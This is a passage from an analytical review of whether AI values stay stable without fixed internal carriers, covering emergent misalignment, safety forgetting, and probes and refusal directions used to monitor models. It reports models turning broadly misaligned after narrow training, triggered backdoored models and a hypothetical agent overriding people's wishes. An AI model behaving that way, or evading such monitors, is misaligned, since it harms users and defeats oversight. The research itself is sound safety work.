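The largest difference from brains is that developers can stop a network's drift by freezing its weights. A network drifts only as it is trained, so with frozen weights the same input will produce the same activations a year later, apart from small rounding differences or any randomness built into the model. A developer who keeps an old checkpoint can also run it beside the new one and compare their behaviour directly, which is impossible with a mouse's brain because its earlier state can't be restored.

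## Do an AI system's values need fixed internal carriers to stay stable?

The evidence on drift supports a simple argument that they do not:

1. Brains, and at least one language model, keep performing a function while the neurons that carry it change.
2. So a function can stay stable without the same neurons carrying it throughout.
3. An AI system's value is a function in this sense.
4. So a value can stay stable without the same neurons carrying it throughout.

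The step from 1 to 2 is sound, because one real case is enough to show that something is possible. The evidence for 1 is good but narrow. Mice kept turning the right way in the T-maze, and Wilam found that a code model kept predicting what Python's grammar requires while the neurons carrying each construct kept changing. Each case involves a single skill, and a direction in the population's activity or a small core of neurons may have stayed fixed in both. The most durable self-healing readouts also relied on connections that never changed. The argument therefore counts against the idea that a stable value needs particular neurons, but it leaves open whether a stable value needs some other kind of fixed carrier.

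The argument also establishes at most that a value *can* survive a change of carriers, but a developer about to retrain a model needs to know whether it will. The whole argument depends on step 3, which may be wrong because a value may be a different sort of thing from the ability to predict a colon.

### Disposition or stored representation?

On the dispositional view, valuing honesty means being disposed to act honestly across a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. Dispositions do not depend on any particular mechanism. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, although they are made of different materials and break for different reasons. If values are like this, step 3 is true, and fixed carriers are unnecessary almost by definition. Defining a value as a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes over others already assumes the dispositional view.

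On the representational view, a value is an internal state that stands for what the system values and guides its choices. In a simple case, a planning program reads the stored rule "do not deceive users" before it picks a reply. This view easily explains how two systems can behave alike without having the same values. One system might give accurate answers because its goal is honesty, while another gives them because its goal is approval and its users check what it tells them. A dispositionalist can reply that these systems also differ in their dispositions, since their answers would differ if the users stopped checking. The representationalist will respond that the stored goals explain why their answers would differ.

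The representational view makes step 3 less obvious, but it does not imply the fixed-carrier claim. A rule copied to a new page will still guide decisions if the reader knows where to look, because the copy preserves the rule's content and its link to decisions. Only a stronger version of the view, which identifies the value with one particular physical trace, requires fixed carriers, and that version needs separate evidence.

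Research on language models tends to combine the two views. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe a model's values as hidden positions behind its answers, which sounds representational. But they measure a value through the stances the model takes. For a topic T, such as immigration, the value is

v(T) = average over questions and answers of (p_support, p_neutral, p_oppose),

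where each p is the probability that an answer takes that stance. A model with v = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) mostly supports immigration. Nothing in this measure refers to the inside of the network, so it would not change if every neuron swapped roles and the answers stayed the same.

### The same weights, different conduct

Carriers may be able to change without harm, and emergent misalignment is evidence that keeping them fixed would not guarantee a value. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training a language model to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes suggested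 self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views when asked questions unrelated to code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original experiment used 6,000 code examples. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same sort of code as material for a security course.

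Later experiments produced the effect by training very few numbers. They used low-rank adapters, which leave a model's original table of weights W alone and add a simple correction to it. The simplest adapter, of rank 1, consists of two lists of numbers, a and b. Leaving out a scaling factor, a layer that receives the activity x then produces

Wx + b(a·x).

The layer does what it did before, then adds the pattern b in proportion to how well its input matches a. For a table of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, this means training 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million. Kaczér and colleagues report that Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers, in models with as few as half a billion weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter in a 14-billion-weight model.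 They multiplied the adapter's effect by a large scaling factor, so training few numbers did not necessarily mean changing the layer's output only slightly. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 update was also enough to install safe behaviour in a 14-billion-weight model.

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay frozen. If the original weights give an honest answer a score of 3 and a flattering answer a score of 1, the model answers honestly. An adapter that adds 4 to the flattering answer's score raises it to 5 and reverses the choice, even though the original weights have not changed. Protecting the known carriers of a value therefore does not protect the value, because other weights, whether added or retrained, can outweigh them. A developer could rule this out only by freezing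 every weight and adding none, which would stop the model from learning anything new.

The amount of change in a model's weights is also a poor predictor of how much its behaviour changes. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-weight model on the insecure code. When they used low-rank adapters, 3.4 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they let training adjust every weight. They suggest that a restricted update uses a general tendency to misbehave as a shortcut, whereas a full update can learn the narrow task by itself. Training every weight does not reliably prevent broad misalignment, however. When the examples were openly bad medical advice, full training led to misalignment in about 24 per cent of answers.

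Follow-up work has raised doubts about how researchers measure the effect. Most studies use a small set of questions and have another language model judge the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and thirteen training sets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers even after training on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on aesthetic tastes, 5.9 per cent of coherent answers were misaligned, comparable to the 4.0 per cent that Kaczér and colleagues found after training a small model on insecure code. Some of what researchers call misalignment may therefore be a general disturbance from odd training data. This is a reason to distrust small percentages, but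 the behaviour changed in either case, so the results still count against the idea that fixed carriers are enough.

### Does misconduct have a carrier of its own?

If values are stored representations, researchers should be able to find, block and move them. Nadaf's experiments are the best evidence that something like this is possible. Nadaf took a model with no harmful fine-tuning and had it read the same answers twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity defined a small set of directions, called a subspace. When Nadaf removed this subspace from the model's activity throughout training on harmful examples, none of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent without the removal. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. When Nadaf added the subspace to the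 original model's activity, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

Once a model was misaligned, however, three edits to its weights failed to remove the disposition. After the most precise edit, about 97 per cent of the carrier re-formed within the subspace that Nadaf had just cleared. This return to the same place favours a version of the fixed-carrier claim. But the work has one author and covers one model, and blocking the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples.

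Other experiments suggest that similar misconduct can have different internal carriers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on different harmful material and extracted a "misalignment direction" from each. The directions from bad medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the copy trained on bad medical advice made that copy more misaligned.

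Drake and Eberstadt were also surprised to find that misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent when they steered a model away from the suspected direction during training on bad medical advice. So a developer who suppresses or freezes what looks like the carrier of a value can make the model behave worse.

These experiments compared separately trained copies, and none followed a single model as a value moved from one direction to another. They show that a disposition can have more than one possible carrier, but not that it can change carriers without interruption.

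*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival account, in which the narrow training damages good behaviour instead of activating bad behaviour. On this account, safe conduct in many areas depends on shared directions, so training that suppresses them in one area weakens them everywhere. If that is right, a model needs working carriers of its values at every moment, but it does not follow that they must always be the same ones. A bridge also needs pillars at all times, yet engineers can replace them one by one.

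### An input that never occurs in training

The argument from drift has a more serious weakness. Researchers observe a stable function only where they test it, and, as in the smallest network with an unused second input, drift can alter the output elsewhere. For a case closer to values, take a tiny model with two inputs,

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and let the output be how cautiously it acts. The input x₁ is 1 when a request comes from a person, and x₂ is 1 when it comes from another AI system. In training, every request comes from a person, so x₂ is always 0. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) then give the same output on every training example. But on a request from an AI system, the input (0, 1), the first pair gives 0 and the second gives 5. If the weights drifted from one pair to the other, no test on the training inputs could detect it.

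Ordinary training would not cause that particular drift. The correction to w₂ is proportional to x₂, so while x₂ is 0 the weight stays where it is unless something else disturbs it. The danger is greater when tested and untested inputs share weights. Let both inputs feed one hidden neuron, with weights a and v, and let the neuron reach the output through a weight b:

output = b(ax₁ + vx₂).

Noisy training can trade a against b, as in the smallest network that can drift.

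| Weights (a, v, b) | Caution towards a person | Caution towards an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3), before drift | 6 | 3 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1, 12) | 6 | 12 |
| (3, 1.5, 2) | 6 | 3 |

In the second and third rows, caution towards people is unchanged, but caution towards AI systems falls in one and rises in the other. The weight v on that input stayed the same in both, so fixing v, the obvious carrier, would not have prevented these changes.

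In the last row, by contrast, both weights into the hidden neuron grew by half and the weight out of it shrank to match, so the output is the same on every possible input. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections also leaves every output unchanged. On the dispositional view, changes like these cannot alter any value, however much the tuning of individual neurons changes, so the argument from drift holds for them. For changes that preserve the output only on tested inputs, the argument establishes nothing about behavior on other inputs, and a researcher cannot tell from a steady test score which kind of change has occurred.

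How much this matters in practice depends on how freely real models can move in directions that affect values. Nadaf looked for a flat direction, along which a model could move a little with almost no increase in loss, and did not find one. Along every direction tested, the loss rose with the square of the distance, as it does around an ordinary minimum, and it rose about seven times more steeply in the subspace linked to misalignment than in a random one. If that holds generally, training would counteract random drift into misconduct, but only while it includes examples that would reveal the misconduct.

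Behavior on new inputs is also less arbitrary than in the tiny model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for solutions that fitted the narrow training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Li and colleagues could predict where misalignment would appear before they trained a model, by measuring how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training examples in the original model's activity. The trained model tended to give worse answers to prompts that were closer to those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and a score for harmful intent.

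But a developer can use such regularities only by testing the right inputs. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied the topic of the harmful examples (medicine, finance or sport) separately from the task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread readily across topics but less readily across tasks. A test that covers many topics but only the advice task could therefore be misleading. Repairs can also generalise unevenly; *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding that further training fixed a model's misbehaviour in chat-like settings but not outside them.

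Training data can change a model's behaviour even when it has no visible connection to that behaviour. In subliminal learning, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model and picks up traits that do not appear in those outputs. Askin and colleagues describe earlier work in which students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's number sequences. In their own experiments, the misalignment passed to the student even though the student wrote its own answers to harmless prompts and the teacher only scored them. This is directed change rather than drift, but it is an example of the problem in the table, where training on one kind of input alters behaviour on another through shared weights.

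### How values change during training

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances that language models expressed during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. At many checkpoints, they asked models with 3 to 8 billion weights 550 questions on eleven topics. They collected five answers to each question and used another model to classify the stances. They call any change in expressed values drift, including change due to learning, so their term is broader than representational drift.

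Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In a Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and had nearly reached its peak after 9 per cent of the training. The same model moved towards support when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. Each shift matched the leaning of the training set, as 72 per cent of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Neither set was meant to teach values. The model's neutral answers may also reflect a cautious style copied from the older chatbot in WildChat, in which case the measure picks up style as well as values.

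The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that with standard data it rarely changes the values set earlier. Their figures include some exceptions, such as one method that raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the general stability to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed mainly in style. When they built pairs with opposite stances, one method raised support for immigration by 0.53. Another, PPO, hardly changed it in either direction.

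PPO kept the stances stable because its training objective penalizes Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference copy of the earlier model. This divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's. Weakening the penalty made the stances move more. The weights were free to change throughout, since the penalty applied to the model's outputs.

Values that a model acquires earlier may last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites evidence that later fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning but not behaviour from pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining included extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 per cent for models with the same post-training but no extra text in pretraining. Yet models trained on extra text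 about *misbehaving* AI also ended up better than the baseline, so early influences do not always persist in the expected direction.

Results are less consistent for midtraining, an intermediate stage in which developers train a model on documents about the values they want it to have. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the effects of midtraining sometimes survived later reinforcement learning and sometimes disappeared when the model learned to reason at length.

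These studies did not track which neurons or directions carried the values, so they cannot show whether the stable values were still carried by the same ones. But they show that stability depends heavily on what later training rewards.

### What could supply the correction?

In the models of the brain, drift is harmless only when something repairs the readout, and a code model's skill survives because every training example tests it. A value is protected in the same way only if something keeps testing it, which training on other tasks usually doesn't do. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on 5,000 school mathematics problems. Afterwards it complied with 66 per cent of harmful requests, although nothing in the mathematics encouraged this. This is forgetting rather than drift, as one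 would expect when the error signal for a value disappears.

The same study compared ways of preventing the loss, two of which amount to a test of the fixed-carrier approach against a corrective signal. The first, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most for refusals:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value in the safe model and Fᵢ estimates its importance. The other, dark experience replay, lets the weights move but stores some harmful requests along with the safe model's output scores z, and penalises the new model for departing from them:

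loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖².

After the mathematics training, the model with anchored weights still complied with 44.8 per cent of harmful requests. The model with replay complied with 0.5 per cent, using only 250 stored examples, and its mathematics score fell from 24.8 to 22.0 per cent. Anchoring worked better with other training data, and a stronger penalty would presumably have preserved more refusals but limited learning further. Even so, replay, which checks the behaviour, was far more efficient than anchoring, which holds the carriers in place.

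Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to prevent emergent misalignment. Penalising changes in the model's internal activity had almost no effect. A KL penalty on its outputs worked, but it also stopped the model from learning a harmless arithmetic task in which familiar symbols had new meanings. The best overall method mixed in 5 per cent of ordinary, well-behaved examples. To choose them, the team gave each example the score

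(loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / loss of aligned model,

apart from a small term that stabilises the division. An answer with a loss of 1.0 for the aligned model and 1.8 for the misaligned ones scores 0.8, and examples with high scores are those that a misaligned model would find hardest to predict. After the team had also removed refusals from the selection, this cut misaligned answers by about 94 per cent on average in a 7-billion-weight model.

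Mixing in alignment data therefore preserves the behaviour that researchers measure, but it is less certain whether it preserves the value. In Alssum and colleagues' harder test, where a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the model with replay complied with 2.3 per cent of harmful requests. It also refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 1.3 per cent after plain training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that too many safety examples made a model reject harmless questions. A model that refuses more of everything has not kept the same value, because caution includes distinguishing dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

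Evidence on repairing a misaligned model is also mixed. Askin and colleagues could reverse emergent misalignment with aligned examples of almost any task or topic. Rao and colleagues at first saw a model recover after 40 good examples, but the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They also found that sudden turns in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently track the model's behaviour.

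All these signals have the same limit as the self-healing readout, which treats its own output as correct. Replay and KL penalties preserve the reference model's behavior, including its mistakes, and only on the inputs that developers choose to check.

### Systems that keep learning

A developer who freezes a model after training can choose the corrective data in advance. The alignment researcher Seth Herd is concerned with future systems that have general human-level abilities, act on their own and keep learning while in use. He argues that researchers think a great deal about how to align such a system but much less about how to keep it aligned, which he calls the alignment stability problem.

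Herd accepts that some systems would stabilise themselves. A capable agent that cares about outcomes has a reason to stop its goals from changing, because a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. He thinks this works well if the agent has one coherent goal. But a system with many goals has to balance them, and learning can change its understanding of what each goal means. Suppose a system aims to respect people's wishes, and years of experience persuade it that a person's real wishes are those they would have if better informed. It might then override what people actually ask for. Its behaviour would have changed even if the stored goal and its carrier had not.

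Shard theory, developed by Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful. It holds that reinforcement learning builds many separate influences on an agent's decisions, called shards, each active in the situations where it earned reward. Turner has described how one might train an agent to value diamonds by linking them to reward across many kinds of task. He also argues that the dominant shards would resist value drift by steering the agent away from experiences that would tie rival shards more closely to reward. People similarly refuse to try an addictive drug because they foresee what it would make them want. In this account, the agent's present values provide the corrective signal, so it needs no outside supervisor or fixed neurons.

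Herd replies that this could protect an agent's central value from sudden change, but would not protect its other values or prevent drift too slow and subtle for the agent to notice. The agent must also recognise a corrupting experience in advance to avoid it, which is hard to do. Agents that build their own successors raise a further worry. Each generation will probably retain skills such as making tools and acquiring resources, because those skills remain useful. No similar pressure corrects a successor whose idea of caring for people differs slightly from its predecessor's, and small differences could add up over many generations.

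Human experience gives some reason for optimism about stable values. Herd observes that most people keep their important values while their beliefs change, and that someone who gains or loses a religion usually still wants to help others. But this stability may depend on a steady supply of rewards, such as the pleasure of making someone happy, and human values have not been tested within one lifetime for longer than about a century. Stable values can also be bad, since some people are cruel all their lives.

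Herd has since come to favour systems that follow instructions over systems with values of their own, at least as a first step. People could then notice changes and correct them, though he warns that this would leave competing groups of people in charge of very powerful machines. Human oversight would supply the missing error signal, provided people could tell when a value had changed.

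## Can a tool that reads values inside a network go out of date?

Detecting a change in an AI system's values inside the network could let people notice it sooner than waiting for bad behaviour. Two tools that might help are the probe and the steering direction, a pattern of activity that researchers add to or remove from a network to change what it does. Researchers fit both to the network at a particular time, so later training could put them out of date. Engineers who build brain implants already have this problem with decoders and have found ways to keep old ones working.

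### Decoders in brain implants

An implanted brain–computer interface records activity in motor areas of the brain so that a person with paralysis can control a device, such as a cursor on a screen. A decoder estimates the person's intended movement from this activity. To fit the decoder, engineers need labelled data, meaning recordings from moments when they know what the person was trying to do.

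A decoder with fixed weights soon gets worse. According to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, the set of signals an implant picks up can change within days or even a few hours. Engineers can fit a new decoder for every session, but this interrupts normal use. It may also force the user to learn how each new decoder behaves, as *From monkeys to humans* notes.

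Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, kept the old decoder and corrected its input instead. Their method starts with factor analysis, which describes the activity of many electrodes with a few underlying signals, called factors:

x = Λz + noise,

where x is the activity at the electrodes, z is the list of factors and Λ is a table of loadings, which say how strongly each electrode follows each factor. (The formula leaves out each electrode's average activity.) Factor analysis can describe the same activity with its axes turned in any direction, so the factors from two days need not match. The method therefore looks for the rotation R that brings the later loadings closest to those of the reference day, by minimising

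‖Λ_reference − Λ_later R‖².

Suppose two electrodes have loadings of (2, 0) and (0, 1) on the reference day, and the decoder moves the cursor right in proportion to the first factor. When the factors are (3, 1), the electrodes register 6 and 1, and the cursor moves right at a speed of 3. On a later day, factor analysis gives the same electrodes loadings of (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The readings 6 and 1 now correspond to factors of (−1, 3), so the old decoder would move the cursor left. Rotating the factors by a quarter turn brings them back to (3, 1), and the cursor moves right again.

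If an electrode has started to record a different neuron, factor analysis can estimate its new loadings from how its activity varies with that of the other electrodes. Some electrodes must have kept their old signals so that the new loadings can be aligned with the old ones, but the method doesn't require knowing which movement the user intended.

Degenhart and colleagues tested the method on monkeys controlling a cursor during severe, abrupt disturbances to the recordings. The monkeys regained proficient control under several kinds of disturbance and over multiple days, and the method could outperform recalibration with labelled data. The alignment that Gallego and colleagues used is harder to apply outside the laboratory, because the engineer has to match each moment of a movement to the corresponding moment on another day, and everyday movements rarely have clear beginnings and ends.

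Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*, added information about time to the alignment. Earlier methods that worked without labels treated each moment as a separate sample. If activity passed through three states in one order during a reach to the right and in reverse during a reach to the left, the unordered samples from both reaches would look the same. Their method, NoMAD, uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next, to model how activity changes over time, and aligns the two days using that model.

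A decoder can decline for reasons other than drift in the brain. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* lists electrode movement, device wear, and changes in the neurons or the user's behaviour as possible causes. Alan Degenhart told Carnegie Mellon University that the signals may be unstable because the electrodes record different neurons over time. When an electrode moves, the decoder loses its input, but the brain's circuits still receive the same signals.

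Artificial networks have no electrodes that could slip. If an old probe gives different results on the same inputs, the network has changed.

### Probes for harmful requests

A probe can keep working even after a good deal of retraining. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. The training prompts came from a collection that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models that developers had made by training the base model further. One was an ordinary chat model, and the other was a distilled model trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model.

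The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the Llama model, the probe's AUC was 0.908 before the extra training and 0.897 on the distilled version. A new probe fitted to the distilled version reached 0.930. Across all eight successors, the old probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the new probes did slightly better than the old one every time.

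The probes kept working although the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If the turn were the only change, and the two groups of prompts formed equal round clouds, an old probe would keep a share cos θ of the available separation after a turn of θ, or 87 per cent for 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, more than this formula predicts in all four cases. A probe's score is a weighted sum, so movement in the probe's null space does not affect it, and some of the rotation probably happened there. Directions for unrelated properties turned by similar amounts during distillation, so the change was not specific to harmfulness.

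In practice, a probe raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, and the AUC does not depend on that threshold. In a second set of prompts, the base-model probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of them, although the AUC for this set had changed little. This can happen when drift shifts all the scores in the same direction, in which case the developer needs a new threshold but not a new probe.

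Tsatsos cites related successes, including a 2024 Anthropic study of models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave after a trigger. Directions that detected the trigger in one model also worked in models with different hidden goals, but only if the models shared a base model. Transferring directions between base models takes an extra step, like the alignment in brain implants. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes from a small Pythia model to a larger one using a mapping between their activations. Most worked reasonably well without refitting, but those for programming languages and human languages worked only after refitting.

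Tsatsos measured what the probes could detect, not how the models behaved, so the results would not have shown whether a successor model had begun to help with every harmful request.

### Probes for truth

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with models' own answers before and after post-training. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and another was to judge whether a statement was true. The measure, d′, is the distance between the scores for two groups of items, in units of their spread. It is 0 for guessing and negative if the scores tend to be reversed.

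In the authorship task, how much an old probe lost depended on where in the prompt Laubrock applied it. At the words of the text itself, it lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, it lost between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. A tool that reads a model's decision may therefore go out of date sooner than one that reads what the model has been told.

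On negated statements about geography, such as "Lyon is not in France", probes fitted to the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, separated true from false perfectly, with the maximum possible d′ of 4.54. The models' answers were much worse, with a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Both answered "False" almost every time, so these figures reflect how strongly the models leaned towards "False" on each statement. After post-training, the d′ of the answers rose to 3.10 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus.

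In the upper layers of OLMo 2, the probes transferred between the base and final versions without loss. A developer who monitored only the probes would have seen no change, even though the model's answers improved greatly.

A probe can also fail on new material when the model has not changed. Laubrock fitted probes to simple statements such as "Lyon is in France" and applied them to negated ones in the same base model. The probes got most of the negated statements backwards (−1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus), apparently because they detected whether a city and a country belong together, not whether the statement was true, and ignored the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, probes of the same kind separated the negated statements in the right direction.

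These experiments provide only indirect evidence about honesty, because a model can misjudge a negated statement without lying. A test of honesty would need cases where the model can give the right answer but has a reason not to.

### Refusal directions after fine-tuning

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by subtracting a network's average activity for harmless requests from its average activity for harmful ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that this direction tends to drift during instruction fine-tuning and that the drift is one of the main causes of lost safety. In its experiments, holding the direction in place reduced the risk of losing safety.

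A direction found before fine-tuning can still have an effect afterwards. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a Llama chat model fine-tuned on medical data. The researchers took the refusal direction from the model before this training and built it into the weights of the fine-tuned model, at the layer where they now found refusal, since that layer can change. The attack success rate fell from 18.4 to 10.8 per cent for one set of attacks and from 31 to 4 per cent for an automated attack called GCG. Another measure stayed at zero, and one rose from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent.

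But the angle between the old and new directions is a poor guide to behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn. Some copies trained on these tasks alone. Others also trained on a fixed set of 500 safety examples, either by imitating written answers (mostly refusals) or by matching the original model's outputs. After each task, the researchers extracted a new refusal direction r, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from the model's activity:

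x′ = x − r(r·x).

They used separate prompts to check how many refusals disappeared.

| Model and training | Cosine similarity to the old direction | Harmful requests answered | Refusals lost when the current direction is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral, with written answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, with output matching | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
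| Llama, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, with written answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, with output matching | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

In Mistral, training on tasks alone and training with written answers turned the direction by almost the same angle, yet one made the model more compliant with harmful requests and the other made it refuse nearly all of them. The copy that kept its direction almost unchanged also kept most of the original model's bad behaviour. (The negative figure means that refusals became more common, but that copy refused only 15 per cent of the test prompts to begin with, so a small change looks large.)

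Mistral with written answers refused 66.4 per cent of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, compared with 13.0 per cent for the original model, so low compliance did not mean that the value was intact either.

### A check at two checkpoints

These studies each cover part of what a developer would need to know. Suppose the developer has a chat model that refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones, and a probe that distinguishes the two. After further training, the developer could check the probe as follows:

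1. Give the old and new checkpoints the same held-out requests, of kinds that did not appear among the probe's training examples. Record how often each checkpoint refuses the harmful ones and the harmless ones.
2. Apply the old probe to the new checkpoint without changing its weights. Check whether it still ranks the requests correctly and whether its threshold still works.
3. Fit a new probe to the new checkpoint with the original labelled examples. Compare it with a classifier that sees only the words of the request, in case both are detecting alarming vocabulary.
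4. Remove the old probe's direction from both checkpoints and the new probe's direction from the new one, each time repeating the first step. Remove some random directions too, to see how much damage any removal causes.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how the results can differ. The network refuses a request if a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is at least 2. The old probe reads only neuron 1 and uses the same threshold. Each pair of numbers in the last four columns gives the result for a harmful request, then for a harmless one.

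| Checkpoint | Activity for a harmful request | Activity for a harmless request | Network's weights | Refusal score | Old probe | Refusal score without neuron 1 | Refusal score without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |
| New, carrier moved | (1, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| New, readout changed | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
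| New, information copied | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

When the carrier has moved from neuron 1 to neuron 2, the old probe fails, but a new one works and behaviour stays the same. Removing neuron 2 now stops the refusals, while removing neuron 1 no longer affects them. Wilam's code model came close to this pattern. At the end of training, removing a construct's early carriers did less damage than removing its current ones.

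An old probe can also fail for a less interesting reason, such as a shifted threshold. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two further possibilities. Harmful requests may no longer produce much activity in the region linked to refusal, or the region itself may have turned. To measure the turn, the paper compares sets of k directions from before and after training, B₀ and B_t:

drift = 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_*,

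where the last term adds up how closely the two sets align. For a single direction, the drift is 1 minus the size of the cosine, or 0.28 for the Mistral copy trained with written answers. Low drift combined with weak activity would suggest that the requests have moved and the region has not.

If the old probe still works but behaviour has changed, as in the third row, the probe is not reading what now drives behaviour. Removing the probe's direction from the *old* checkpoint shows whether that direction ever drove behaviour. In the table, neuron 1 controlled refusals until the network's weights changed. If removing it from the old checkpoint had made no difference, the probe would have been reading something that never affected refusals.

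In the last row, the network now relies on neuron 2, and neuron 1 holds a copy that nothing uses. Only the ablation reveals this. The old probe works and behaviour is unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two things might wrongly conclude that the carrier has stayed in place.

### Information that the network does not use

A refitted probe, like a decoder fitted to a mouse's neurons, shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. In the third row, neuron 1 would be just as informative to a new probe as before, although the network no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In two real models, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes could read the truth of every negated statement, but the models' answers made little use of it or got it backwards. Braun and colleagues showed that a network can also change how well a linear decoder reads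 it without changing its output.

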